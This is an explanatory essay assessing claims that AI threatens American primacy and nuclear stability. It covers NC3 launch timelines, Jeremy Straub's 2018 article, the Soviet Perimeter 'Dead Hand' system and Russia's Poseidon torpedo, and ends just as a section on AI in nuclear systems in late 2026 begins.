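# Advanced AI as a threat to American primacy, nuclear stability and national security: the arguments and the evidence

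## What is being claimed, and which ideas are needed to judge it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people once thought only a human mind could do. Since about 2017, politicians and scholars have argued that it could change which states are strongest and how safe they are from one another. In the United States, this argument is usually a warning made up of three separate claims. The first is that AI could end American primacy, or hegemony. A state has primacy when it has more military, economic and political power than any rival, which lets it shape the rules other states follow. The second is that AI could weaken the balance that has so far prevented nuclear war. The third is that AI could expose the United States to new kinds of attack, for instance on the computers its forces and economy depend on.

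Each claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a rival builds better AI than the United States, and over twenty years its economy and conventional (non-nuclear) forces pull ahead. American primacy would be gone, but both sides' nuclear forces may be as hard to destroy as before. Suppose instead that the United States stays ahead and uses its lead to track a rival's missile submarines. Primacy would be intact, but the American lead in AI would have made the nuclear balance less stable. A criminal group that used AI to break into American power companies would do real damage to national security without changing either primacy or the nuclear balance.

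The claims overlap at some points. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from a US think tank, warn that AI could disrupt the orders or the sensor data in the American nuclear command system. They add that AI-enabled cyberattacks on parts of that system could look like an attack on American nuclear capabilities, and that the wrong state might be blamed. A new kind of attack would then also threaten the nuclear balance, but showing this takes more than showing that AI is good at hacking. The step from technological leadership to primacy also needs a separate argument. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls leadership in a technology "less than half the battle" for military power, because the winners in periods of technological change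 are generally those who work out the strategy and doctrine to exploit it.

The most familiar warning about AI and nuclear war, which Jeremy Straub put to a general audience in January 2018, is that states will let machines launch the missiles. In most of the other routes to nuclear war, a person still gives the order, because software has reported something false, because leaders fear that their weapons are about to be destroyed, or because a conventional war is moving faster than they can follow. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) adds the risk that someone might hack or lose control of uncrewed bombers or submarines carrying nuclear weapons. Evidence that states will not automate launch therefore does not show that the other routes are unlikely.

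### Two states in a crisis

Most of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy fits into one example. States A and B are in a quarrel over an island. Each has 300 nuclear warheads, 200 on missiles in fixed silos and 100 on submarines at sea. (The numbers are invented, and chosen to make the sums easy.)

A's generals propose a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy B's nuclear weapons before B can use them. They expect to destroy 90% of B's silo warheads and none of its submarines. That would leave B with 20 warheads on land and 100 at sea, enough to ruin A. B therefore has a second-strike capability, meaning it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. If A has one too, the two live under mutual assured destruction, in which attacking first means one's own ruin. Horowitz and colleagues stress that each side must also recognise this about the other. When both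 do, there is strategic stability, meaning no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. A and B may still go to war over the island, but neither has to start a nuclear war for fear that the other will strike first.

If A then acquires sensors and software that can find nine in ten of B's submarines, the same strike would leave B with 30 warheads, and A might hope to survive those with some missile defence. Stability also depends on what B believes about A's abilities. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), a collection of expert essays, describes as worrisome the case of a state that takes destabilising steps only because it thinks another state's AI could defeat its retaliation. B could easily be wrong about A's AI, because outsiders can hardly count or inspect software as they would missiles.

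B has several ways to respond, all of them dangerous. It can adopt launch on warning, a posture of firing once sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed. This saves the 200 silo warheads but depends entirely on the sensors being right. It can use pre-delegation, giving subordinates authority in advance to launch under stated conditions, such as losing contact with the capital. B could then retaliate even if its leaders were dead, but more people would be able to launch nuclear weapons. It can build an automated launch system, which, once switched on, can fire nuclear weapons without a further human decision. A related device is the dead hand, a system meant to ensure retaliation after a country's leaders have died in an attack, such as the Soviet Union's Perimeter. Or B can strike first, while it still has 300 warheads. A knows this, so it has a new reason to hurry. Horowitz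 and colleagues expect the states that most fear losing their second strike to be most tempted by risky automation.

The crisis can also escalate without anyone wanting it to. Escalation is accidental if a technical fault launches one of A's missiles. It is inadvertent if A acts deliberately but does not know which line it is crossing, for example by bombing a radar it thinks is part of B's air defence when B relies on it for nuclear warning.

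### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, computers, links and people that warns of attack and carries launch orders. The American version consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It must ensure that the weapons always fire when the president orders it, usually called positive control, and never fire otherwise, usually called negative control (Hays, *On the Precipice*, 2026). Much of the dispute about automation concerns the conflict between these two requirements, since a machine that makes retaliation more certain may also make a mistaken launch more likely.

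A long-range missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine stationed nearby takes about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The table assumes the 30-minute case. Its times come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), which is one scholar's reconstruction, not an official timetable. The column on software draws on *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), which infers part of its account because much of the system is secret.

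| Minutes after launch | What happens | What software does or could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume | Filter: signal processing picks launches out of the data |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat | Filter: algorithms merge the feeds and raise an alert above preset thresholds; AI could merge them faster |
| 4 to 10 | The president and any advisers within reach join a conference; a commander briefs them on the threat and the options | Advise: software displays options and consequences; AI could recommend one |
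| 10 to 17 | Ground radars pick up the missiles; the president deliberates | Filter and advise: computers update the predicted targets |
| 17 to 18 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with codes | Decide: no software does this in the American system; automated launch would replace this step |
| 18 to 22 | The Pentagon sends the order; crews check it and unlock the missiles | Carry out: software composes the coded message |
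| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Carry out |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to think after the first briefing. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave no time, since its warhead would land at minute 15 and the order would not go out until minute 18. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017) traces the timetable to the Cold War, when the United States wanted to be able to fire its land-based missiles before incoming ones could destroy them. NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, points out that the president also cannot cancel the order if the alarm turns out to be false.

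*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress asked for, disputes the view that the process moves automatically toward a launch. It describes the president and advisers going back and forth between assessing the attack and weighing responses, with a launch possible but not the default. A president can always wait, because the submarines would survive, and successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning for deterrence. Neither source is neutral, since Blair argued for decades that the posture was too dangerous to keep and the study recommends keeping the option. Their accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Blair shows how little time a president has to launch the silo-based missiles before they are hit, and the study shows that a president seldom needs to launch them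 that early.

Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert requires two independent kinds of sensor to agree, such as a satellite and a radar. But in Blair's timeline the radars confirm the attack only between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already on the call. This discrepancy matters for AI because, if Blair is right, the early part of the conference relies on satellite data and software's analysis of it.

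American policy is to keep a human in the loop, which means that a person must take part in every step critical to deciding on and carrying out nuclear use. A state can follow that rule in every row of the table and still let software determine what the person sees. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that this can create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. The human side of this problem is automation bias, psychologists' term for the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

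The American chain is the best documented, and other countries' chains differ. China has a simpler system with less old hardware to replace. India and Pakistan concentrate command close to their political centres, and Saltini and colleagues worry that a single failure could therefore disable it.

### Which AI?

Writers on this subject use "AI" to mean at least four things. The first is rule-based automation, which follows if-then instructions written by people. Nuclear forces and airliners have used it for decades, and it works well until something happens that its rules don't cover. This is what Horowitz and colleagues generally mean by an "autonomous system", even though their title refers to artificial intelligence.

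Machine learning finds patterns in data, so a program meant to recognise a missile attack needs examples. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that it would have to train on simulated attacks, because there is no body of data on real nuclear ones. Such a program can fail badly when reality differs slightly from its training data. An opponent can also tamper with that data, or craft inputs that make the program give wrong answers with high confidence. In 2019 there was broad agreement in Boulanin's volume that the concern should be this brittleness rather than superintelligent machines. That judgement predates today's systems, so it is a better guide to how such software fails than to how much it can now do.

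Large language models are machine-learning systems that train on enormous quantities of text and produce text such as summaries, plans and computer code. One could condense intelligence reports for the briefing at minute 9. Their characteristic fault is hallucination, which means producing fluent but false statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists hallucination among the hazards to manage as AI enters the American nuclear command system, and predicts that AI will be used first in warning sensors and decision-support tools.

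Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match capable humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Much recent writing about an AI race between the United States and China concerns these systems and what the first country to build them could do to the other. So someone who wrote in 2019 that automation would make nuclear forces more reliable and a later author who expects AI to disarm a rival don't necessarily disagree, because they are writing about different kinds of system.

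### What could count as evidence

No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, but that record is weak evidence of how high the risk has been. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, about 77 years ago. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each of those years, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding one throughout would still be 46 per cent. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, it would be 93 per cent. The peaceful record is unsurprising in either case, so it cannot show how much AI would add to the risk. Horowitz concedes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the evidence for an empirical assessment is missing, because AI has only begun to enter nuclear systems, and any judgement must therefore rest on indirect evidence.

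Past accidents show how real warning systems fail and who notices. Chambers and colleagues find it reassuring that people identified every past false missile warning before a president had to make a decision. The same record could also be a run of luck. The cases involved older computers rather than machine learning, and the public list is probably incomplete because of secrecy.

Experiments can isolate a single mechanism, such as deference to machines. In one that Horowitz cites, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid had missed, and followed its advice even when other, fully valid indicators contradicted it. The experiment is good evidence that people defer to machines, but weaker evidence of how a trained warning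 crew would act if it believed its country might be under attack.

Simulations and war games, with humans or language models playing the leaders, let researchers run the same crisis many times and change one condition. But nobody dies if a player launches an attack, and the designer chooses the available moves in advance. These methods are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating the probability of war.

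Declared policy is evidence of what a government wants others to believe, and often of what it intends. But a later government can reverse the policy, and outsiders cannot inspect the command system to check whether practice matches it.

Finally, formal argument shows what follows from given assumptions, as in the story of A and B. If A can find nine in ten of B's submarines, B keeps 30 warheads and has reason to panic, but if A can find only one in ten, B keeps 110 and can wait. The arithmetic is certain, but the answer depends on the detection rate, which hardly anyone outside the navies involved can know.

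## What did Jeremy Straub say in 2018 about AI and nuclear launch?

Jeremy Straub is a computer scientist at North Dakota State University who studies AI for drones, self-driving vehicles and cybersecurity. At the end of January 2018, The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, published his *Artificial intelligence is the weapon of the next Cold War*, an opinion article of about 900 words. Straub worries that the world may be entering a second cold war, or may already be in one, with software replacing nuclear missiles as the weapon of choice. Most of the signs he cites come from ordinary politics: Russia's annexation of Crimea, the expulsion of diplomats by Russia and the United States, and Russian cyberattacks on power plants, banks, hospitals and elections. He adds that most people still find it unthinkable that a major power would use nuclear weapons. Nuclear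 launch takes up three sentences, about a tenth of the article.

### Putin's remark

Straub was reacting to Russian talk about AI, above all to President Vladimir Putin's remark on 1 September 2017 that "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, quotes this translation from the Russian state-funded outlet RT, and other reporters' translations differ slightly. Putin was holding an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region, with an expected online audience of more than a million schoolchildren. The line is not in his opening remarks, which appear in Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017).

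*Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* (Associated Press, 2017) reports that Putin also said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how. Meyer adds that Putin compared this to how Russia shares nuclear technology, and objects that some outlets had presented the remark as a Russian plan to take over the world.

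Straub links to Meyer's report but leaves out Putin's comments about a monopoly and sharing know-how, which makes the remark sound more threatening. Russia had good reason to object to a monopoly, because its AI industry was behind those of China and the United States, as the Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong notes in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*. The remark is therefore decent evidence that Putin thought AI would affect who holds power in the world, but not that Russia was about to lead in AI. It was still influential, and *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

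Straub also cites a later meeting at the Strategic Missile Academy near Moscow, where Putin suggested that AI might help Russia make up for American defence spending nearly ten times its own. As Straub reports them, neither remark is about who or what launches nuclear weapons. He notes that Putin "isn't saying he'll hand over the nuclear launch codes to a computer", and links to the 1983 film *WarGames* as an example of science fiction in which computers launch missiles. According to Meyer, Putin told the students that the side with the better drones would win future wars.

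### The three sentences on nuclear weapons

The nuclear passage follows directly, under the heading "Use of AI for nuclear weapons control". It has three steps:

1. Some nations may fear a surprise attack, either from nuclear weapons on ships and submarines or from weapons stationed near their borders. This may lead them to entrust their self-defence, "including launching counterattacks", to an AI system that can decide quickly.
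2. If an attack came, the AI could act faster than a human operator, and without the operator's possible "hesitation or dissent".
3. A fast, automated response could help convince adversaries that the nation is "ready and willing to launch", which Straub calls the key to mutual assured destruction as a deterrent.

The first step starts from a real problem, since on Blair's timetable a missile from a nearby submarine would land before the president's order could go out. A state in that position could turn to automation, but it could also accept that it may lose its land-based missiles, or it could move more of its warheads to submarines, which don't need to fire in the first 15 minutes. Straub considers only automation, and he doesn't name any country that was leaning towards it.

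The second step is ambiguous, because the "human operator" could be the leader who decides or the crew that carries out the order. Straub's phrase about "decision-making capabilities" suggests the leader, but a link beside the passage to a 2014 *Slate* article about troubles among the US Air Force's missile crews suggests the crew. A machine that fired the missiles on a president's order would take away the crew's chance to refuse but leave the decision on nuclear war to a person, whereas a machine that itself chose to retaliate would be a fully automated launch system.

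Straub also doesn't specify what the machine would count as an attack. If it waited for nuclear explosions on its country's territory, it would resemble a dead hand. If it acted on sensor reports of incoming missiles, the result would be launch on warning with nobody to catch a false alarm. With the phrase "in case of an attack", he assumes that the attack is real. He treats human hesitation only as a delay, although people caught every past false missile warning that Chambers and colleagues know of.

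The third step works only if the adversary knows about the system and believes in it. It is also most useful to a state whose weapons might not survive a first strike. Strategists have since debated at length whether such a system would make war less likely, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reviews their arguments.

### Automated retaliation and automated attack

The claim that unchecked AI could enable automated nuclear attacks is stronger than Straub's. Lori Esposito Murray of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, came close to making it in the title of an opinion article for the centenary of the end of the First World War, *Pairing AI and nukes will lead our autonomous doomsday*. She opens the article more mildly, writing that nuclear use is the area where AI holds "perhaps the most peril".

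Straub's text supports much less than the stronger claim. He describes a machine that retaliates, says only that "some nations" "may" build it, and suggests that its speed could help prevent a war. The word "unchecked" doesn't fit his argument either, since he warns that countries that restrict AI development risk becoming unable to compete, economically or militarily, with those that don't. Governments might agree to a "Digital Geneva Convention" to limit AI conflict, he writes, but militias, criminals and terrorists would ignore it and states could withdraw from it.

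Straub comes closest to the stronger claim in the part of the article on non-nuclear weapons, where he writes that an AI coordinating an attack could use cyber or physical weapons with almost no delay, and could decide to attack "before a human even notices a reason to". His example is an AI that sends a drone to attack a factory, sees other drones coming to defend it, and launches a cyberattack on them without a noticeable pause. He never suggests that a state would give an AI the same freedom with nuclear missiles.

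One could argue from Straub's passage to the stronger claim. If B's automated system retaliates against an attack that never happened, then from A's point of view B has launched an unprovoked nuclear attack. But this argument needs a premise about how often such systems make mistakes, and Straub doesn't supply one.

Straub treats the United States as one of two rivals and applies the danger of falling behind to every country, so he doesn't argue from American hegemony either. China, the main rival in much later American writing about an AI race, appears only in material the article links to. Straub ends with what he calls perhaps the most important point, that sophisticated AI in many countries could deter attacks, as nuclear weapons did during the Cold War. Someone trying to preserve American primacy would be unlikely to welcome that. Cai makes almost the same comparison and also describes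 a new cold war driven by AI, but the resemblance doesn't show that she took either idea from Straub.

The article is weak evidence about nuclear launch. Straub offers no data, model or test, and he doesn't mention Perimeter, which would have been his best example of a state that gave machines a part in nuclear retaliation. His expertise makes him much more credible on drones that have to work without a radio link than on what nuclear-armed governments will choose. He also seems to have written in haste. In January 2018 he said the Cold War had ended more than 30 years earlier, but the Soviet Union had dissolved only 26 years before.

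The article does show that the idea of automated nuclear retaliation had reached general readers by early 2018. Specialists had already begun to write about AI and nuclear weapons, but Horowitz and colleagues still called the effect of AI on nuclear stability "understudied" in December 2019. The outlets that reprinted Straub's article presented it as being about a new cold war. Undark ran it as *AI Is the Weapon of the Next Cold War*, with an introductory line about Russia "leading the way", and Live Science used a headline asking whether AI will power the next cold war. Neither outlet mentioned automated launch in its headline or introduction.

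### Weapons that nobody can call back

Straub's 2018 article links twice to his 2016 paper, *Consideration of the use of autonomous, non-recallable unmanned vehicles and programs*, including at the closing line about deterrence. In the paper, he considers whether a state or other group could deter or threaten an opponent with a vehicle or weaponised software that nobody can recall after release. He compares this to mutual assured destruction and to the *Zanryū Nipponhei*, the Japanese soldiers who held out for years after their country surrendered in 1945.

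The two comparisons have opposite implications. Under mutual assured destruction, a threat works if the enemy believes that retaliation will follow. A weapon that can't be recalled makes the threat more believable in this respect, because its owner can't call it back out of fear or under pressure. The comparison with the Japanese holdouts shows the danger that such a weapon will keep fighting after the war ends. Suppose A releases such drones against B's ports, and the two governments make peace the next day. A can't stop the drones, and when they strike, B has good reason to think that A has broken its word. Straub acknowledged in 2016 that developing the technology would open a "Pandora's Box", but he gave no such warning in the 2018 passage on nuclear weapons.

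The paper gives little support to the idea of handing nuclear retaliation to AI. It is about unmanned vehicles and software, and uses nuclear weapons as a comparison. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled, whether a president or a computer launched it. Automating a nuclear force would change the stage before launch, when a person or a machine must decide whether an attack is real and whether to retaliate.

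### The later version

Straub later combined the 2018 article with two others in *Artificial Intelligence, Cyberattacks & the Next Cold War* (2020), for the *Dakota Digital Review*. The site dates it to December 2020, although according to its notes he consulted some of his sources in January 2021. He kept the three steps of the nuclear passage but removed "nuclear" from its heading. He now describes the weapons near a country's borders as "conventional weapons", so a state might automate its response to a conventional threat as well. He also added that he hopes mutual assured destruction will continue to prevent nuclear war.

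In the merged article, Straub also doubts that AI will "soon enable computers to choose and attack targets on their own". This doubt is older than the nuclear passage, although it looks like a retreat from what he said in 2018. It comes from his *Artificial intelligence cyber attacks are coming*, which The Conversation published in August 2017, where it applied only to cyberattack and cyberdefence. He wrote that people would still have to build the attacking systems and launch them at particular targets. In the merged article he wrote more generally of AI's "offensive and defensive capabilities", so the doubt now seems to cover all AI weapons.

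The doubt and the nuclear passage are compatible if people choose the targets in advance and the machine decides only whether and when to fire. Straub's reasons for the doubt are harder to reconcile with the passage. In 2017 he wrote that AI had difficulty interpreting human actions and that people didn't really trust it with major decisions, and he repeated both points in the merged article. If leaders distrust AI as much as Straub thinks, they are unlikely to let it decide whether to launch a nuclear counterattack, at least until the technology or their opinion of it changes.

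The merged article keeps Straub's closing hope that AI in many countries will deter attacks, but it also weakens the case for it. Straub argues there that fear of retaliation restrains cyberattackers less than it restrains nuclear powers, because the origin of a cyberattack is much easier to hide than that of a missile launch. Such deterrence depends on knowing whom to retaliate against, so the hope is most doubtful for software, which Straub regards as the main weapon of the new cold war.

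Straub recalls that human and mechanical errors "very nearly destroyed the world" several times during the Cold War, to warn that a disastrous cyberattack might happen by mistake. The same history is the obvious objection to an automated nuclear counterattack, but he doesn't raise it when he discusses one.

### Nuclear danger without machine control

Three months after Straub's article, Andrew Lohn and Edward Geist published *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (2018) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They quote the same speech by Putin as Straub, but argue that AI could make nuclear war more likely "even if it never exerts direct control over nuclear weapons". Their article summarises a study for RAND, an American research institute.

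Lohn and Geist describe two ways this could happen. First, governments might use AI to advise them on strategy during a nuclear crisis, and it could give bad advice if an enemy controlled some of its inputs. They point to research in which something as simple as the way a vehicle was painted could lead an AI to a wrong conclusion. Second, if AI can combine data from the world's growing number of sensors and cameras to predict where missiles and submarines are, a government may fear losing its ability to retaliate. Lohn and Geist recall that each Cold War superpower sought the ability to disarm the other and came to believe the other might try it, which raised the risk of accidental nuclear war. They think the problem is harder now that nine nuclear powers have overlapping rivalries. India, for example, has to think about both Pakistan and China.

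Like Straub's, Lohn and Geist's article is short, written for general readers, and has no data of its own. They wrote it more than eight years ago, when AI's most famous successes were in Go and poker, and thought that machines fit to guide decisions in a nuclear crisis were far off. Their worry about tracking doesn't depend on that judgement, because leaders could fear for their submarines without trusting any machine's advice.

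Lohn and Geist also use a broader idea of stability than Straub does. They think it requires deterring adversaries, assuring allies that a nuclear power will defend them, and reassuring adversaries that it won't use its weapons without provocation. They warn that these aims often conflict. Straub's argument for automated retaliation covers only deterrence. If a country announces that a computer will launch a counterattack whenever the country is attacked, its adversary may become more certain of retaliation, but now has to worry about faults in the software as well as the country's intentions.

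## How much of a nuclear launch has been automated, then and now?

The Soviet military's Perimeter system, which some people called the Dead Hand, was the closest real counterpart to the machine Straub described. It had been in service for 33 years when he wrote.

Earlier Soviet launch orders depended on people at every step. Pavel Podvig (2025), who studies Russia's nuclear forces, writes that the military at first sent orders through its ordinary chain of command, by cable or radio. Each unit checked the codes in the order against codes that the General Staff had distributed in advance. In 1967 the Soviet Union began work on Signal, a system for sending missile units any of 30 prepared orders from headquarters. Signal sped up transmission, but somebody at headquarters still had to be alive to send the order, a problem that Perimeter was meant to solve.

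### How Perimeter worked

Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives the fullest popular account, based largely on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had helped build the system. It came into service in 1985, little more than a year after the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners assumed that those missiles would land 10 to 15 minutes after radar picked them up. In Thompson's account, Perimeter worked like this:

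1. In a crisis, a high official switched the system on. The rest of the time it lay semi-dormant.
2. A network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions.
3. If the sensors registered an explosion, the system checked for a working link to the General Staff's war room. If it found one, and a set time passed without further signs of attack (probably between 15 minutes and an hour), it shut down. The designers assumed that in this case someone who could order retaliation was still alive.
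4. If the links were dead, the system transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal layers of command.
5. If the people in the bunker chose to launch, command rockets took off from hardened silos. They carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, and broadcast coded launch orders to the Soviet weapons that had survived.

The officers in the Perimeter bunker can launch only if there has been an explosion and the General Staff is silent. Suppose that Soviet radar mistakes a flock of geese for missiles and the leaders switch Perimeter on. Nothing explodes, so the system stands down. If a Soviet warhead instead goes off by accident at a remote base, the sensors register the explosion, but the line to the General Staff still works, so launch authority stays where it was.

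Seismic and radiation sensors can detect a nuclear explosion but cannot identify the attacker. If a third country had destroyed Moscow during a Soviet-American crisis, the officers would have received the same authority as after an American attack, and would have had to work out for themselves who was responsible.

Yarynich told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to avoid "a tragic mistake", because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out a doubtful alarm. The Soviet Union never told the United States, or even its own arms negotiators, about Perimeter. So although the system may have calmed Soviet leaders, it could not have deterred American leaders as Straub expected automated retaliation to do.

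### Was the final decision human?

Accounts of Perimeter differ most on the fourth and fifth steps. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, collects interviews with Soviet planners, several of whom contradicted one another about the Dead Hand. The table compares their testimony with Yarynich's.

| Witness | Position | Did a machine make the final decision? | Did the system enter service? |
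|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces | Yes: once someone had activated it in a crisis, light, radiation and pressure sensors would trigger a launch of all missiles | Yes |
| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | Former adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The military considered an automatic trigger but thought it too dangerous | No |
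| Vitalii Kataev, 1993 | Former Communist Party adviser on strategic arms | Not completely automatic: someone had to activate it in a crisis | Yes, by the early 1980s |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Missile engineer who said he and his staff designed the sensor trigger | Yes, in the design | No, the high command rejected it |
| Valery Yarynich, 2009 | Colonel who helped build Perimeter | No: the people in the bunker decided | Yes, in 1985 |

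Some of the conflict disappears if we treat the rockets and their trigger separately. Kataev described the Dead Hand as one of two ways to set off the command rockets, so the Soviet Union could have deployed the rockets without the fully automatic trigger. This would fit what Danilevich and Surikov said, and also what Yarynich told Thompson, which was that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985. The dates also allow it. Surikov said Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev turned down his design, and Hines thought this happened after Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Perimeter entered service four months after that appointment.

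Other contradictions remain. Korobushin described an automatic system as if it existed, but Surikov said Korobushin had advised Akhromeyev to reject one. Surikov also said that the sensor trigger "was never realized", whereas Kataev and Yarynich both described sensors as part of the working system. Kataev called the system "not completely automatic", but if the only human act was to switch it on, it was an automated launch system in the strict sense.

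This testimony does not settle the matter. Hines and colleagues warn that some of their records are summaries written from memory or notes, and that many of the Soviet witnesses were uncomfortable with tape recorders. Surikov's interview survives as a summary Hines wrote from his notes. Yarynich was proud of the system and wanted Russia to publicise it, which gave him a reason to present it as safe.

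Even so, the version with people in the bunker is better supported. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Cold War arms race, told ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that the officers were a "so-called human firewall" and had criteria to follow. He describes three of them in a globe-shaped bunker. Bruce Blair, whose timetable of an American launch appears above, described the system as automated in 1993 but was calling it semi-automatic by 2007. He and Yarynich had both been publishing on Perimeter since 1993, so their accounts may not be independent. Repetition has also made the evidence look broader than it is. For example, IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reproduces Thompson's description of the checks almost word for word.

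RAND describes the Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership". This definition makes the two versions easy to confuse, because it fits both a machine that fires by itself and a system in which a junior officer, who is not part of the national leadership, decides whether to launch.

If Yarynich and Hoffman are right, Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation in which a machine checked whether the conditions had been met. The final human decision may still have been a weak safeguard. The officers would have been alone underground, with every instrument indicating that their country had been destroyed, and soldiers train to follow checklists. Hoffman said that people disagree about whether the officers would have deliberated or launched the rockets without hesitation. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done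 in the bunker, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

### What Russian officials have said since

In 2009 Russian officers still refused to discuss Perimeter, and one interview in Moscow ended almost as soon as Thompson raised it. Two years later Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the system was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, warned that it might become ineffective if the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump. Trump responded on 1 August by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

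Medvedev used the system as a public threat, much as Yarynich had hoped when he told Thompson that publicity might let it deter future enemies. None of the three men settled whether a person makes the final decision. Karakayev's statement is good evidence that something named Perimeter was working in 2011, but much weaker evidence about which of the Soviet designs it was.

Perimeter is a backup that matters only if Russia's normal launch process fails. Podvig told Thompson in 2009 that Perimeter had become "just another cog in the machine". The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes the normal process, in which the country's highest political and military leaders decide to use nuclear weapons and a command centre then manages their use. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* sets out a doctrine in which Russia's main option is a counterstrike,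 and Russia recognises an attack by detecting missiles launched at its territory.

### The American arrangement

The United States built much of the same equipment. Its command rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, were Minuteman missiles with radio transmitters in place of warheads. It also had seismic and radiation sensors to detect nuclear explosions around the world. According to Thompson, it never connected the sensors to the rockets because it feared an accident.

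American planners relied on aircraft instead, and from 1961 to 1990 the United States kept a command post called Looking Glass in the air at all times. If an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground, its crew could communicate with the missile silos and had the authority to order a launch. The command rockets would have helped to spread an order that a person had already given. In the present American system, automation also comes after the decision, when software composes the coded message that goes to the crews.

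Both countries therefore used pre-delegation, and if Yarynich is right, both left the final decision to a person. The American crew had authority to launch under arrangements that people had made beforehand, and had to judge for itself whether the command centres on the ground were gone. In the Soviet Union a machine determined this, and the officers in the bunker received their authority as a result. An error in the machine could have given a few isolated officers the power to launch while the country's leaders were still alive, although it would not have launched anything by itself.

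Machines can also make a launch harder. In 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered locks with numerical codes for every American nuclear weapon, so that a rogue officer could not use one. Thompson writes that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, found this irritating and set all the codes to zeros. The Defense Department did not find out until 1977. If this is right, American leaders spent about 15 years trusting a safeguard that their own forces had disabled.

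### Nuclear weapons without a crew

Nuclear-armed ballistic missiles have always been uncrewed, but a newer kind of delivery vehicle travels for hours or days after launch and has to navigate on its own. The clearest example is Russia's Poseidon, a very large nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Putin presented it in a speech on 1 March 2018, a month after Straub's article appeared. In October 2025 he announced that a submarine had released one in a test and that it had run for a time on its reactor. A few days later Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine meant to carry the weapon. The account of the test is Putin's, and neither event shows that Poseidon is in service.

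People on a submarine have to release Poseidon, so the decision to attack is still human. After release, it would operate largely without human control, because seawater blocks most radio signals. At an illustrative speed of 100 km an hour, an illustrative 5,000 km trip would take 50 hours. A long-range missile covers a greater distance in about half an hour. If the war ended during those 50 hours, nobody could reliably stop the weapon, which is the same problem as the Japanese holdouts in Straub's 2016 paper. Horowitz and colleagues' worry about losing control of uncrewed nuclear vehicles applies to Poseidon more than to any missile.

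The US Air Force plans to fly its new bomber, the B-21, with a crew, although the design allows for flight without one. The B-21 will carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said he wanted a pilot in the aircraft, especially for nuclear missions. A crew can turn back when it receives a recall order, and can notice that something is wrong when the radio is silent. But the Air Force could reverse its choice without designing a new aircraft, so the plan is evidence of its current preference more than of a permanent limit on automation.

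### AI in nuclear systems in late 2026

As Yarynich described it, Perimeter ran on if-then rules rather than machine learning. There is little public evidence about the use of machine learning in nuclear systems, and most of it is American.

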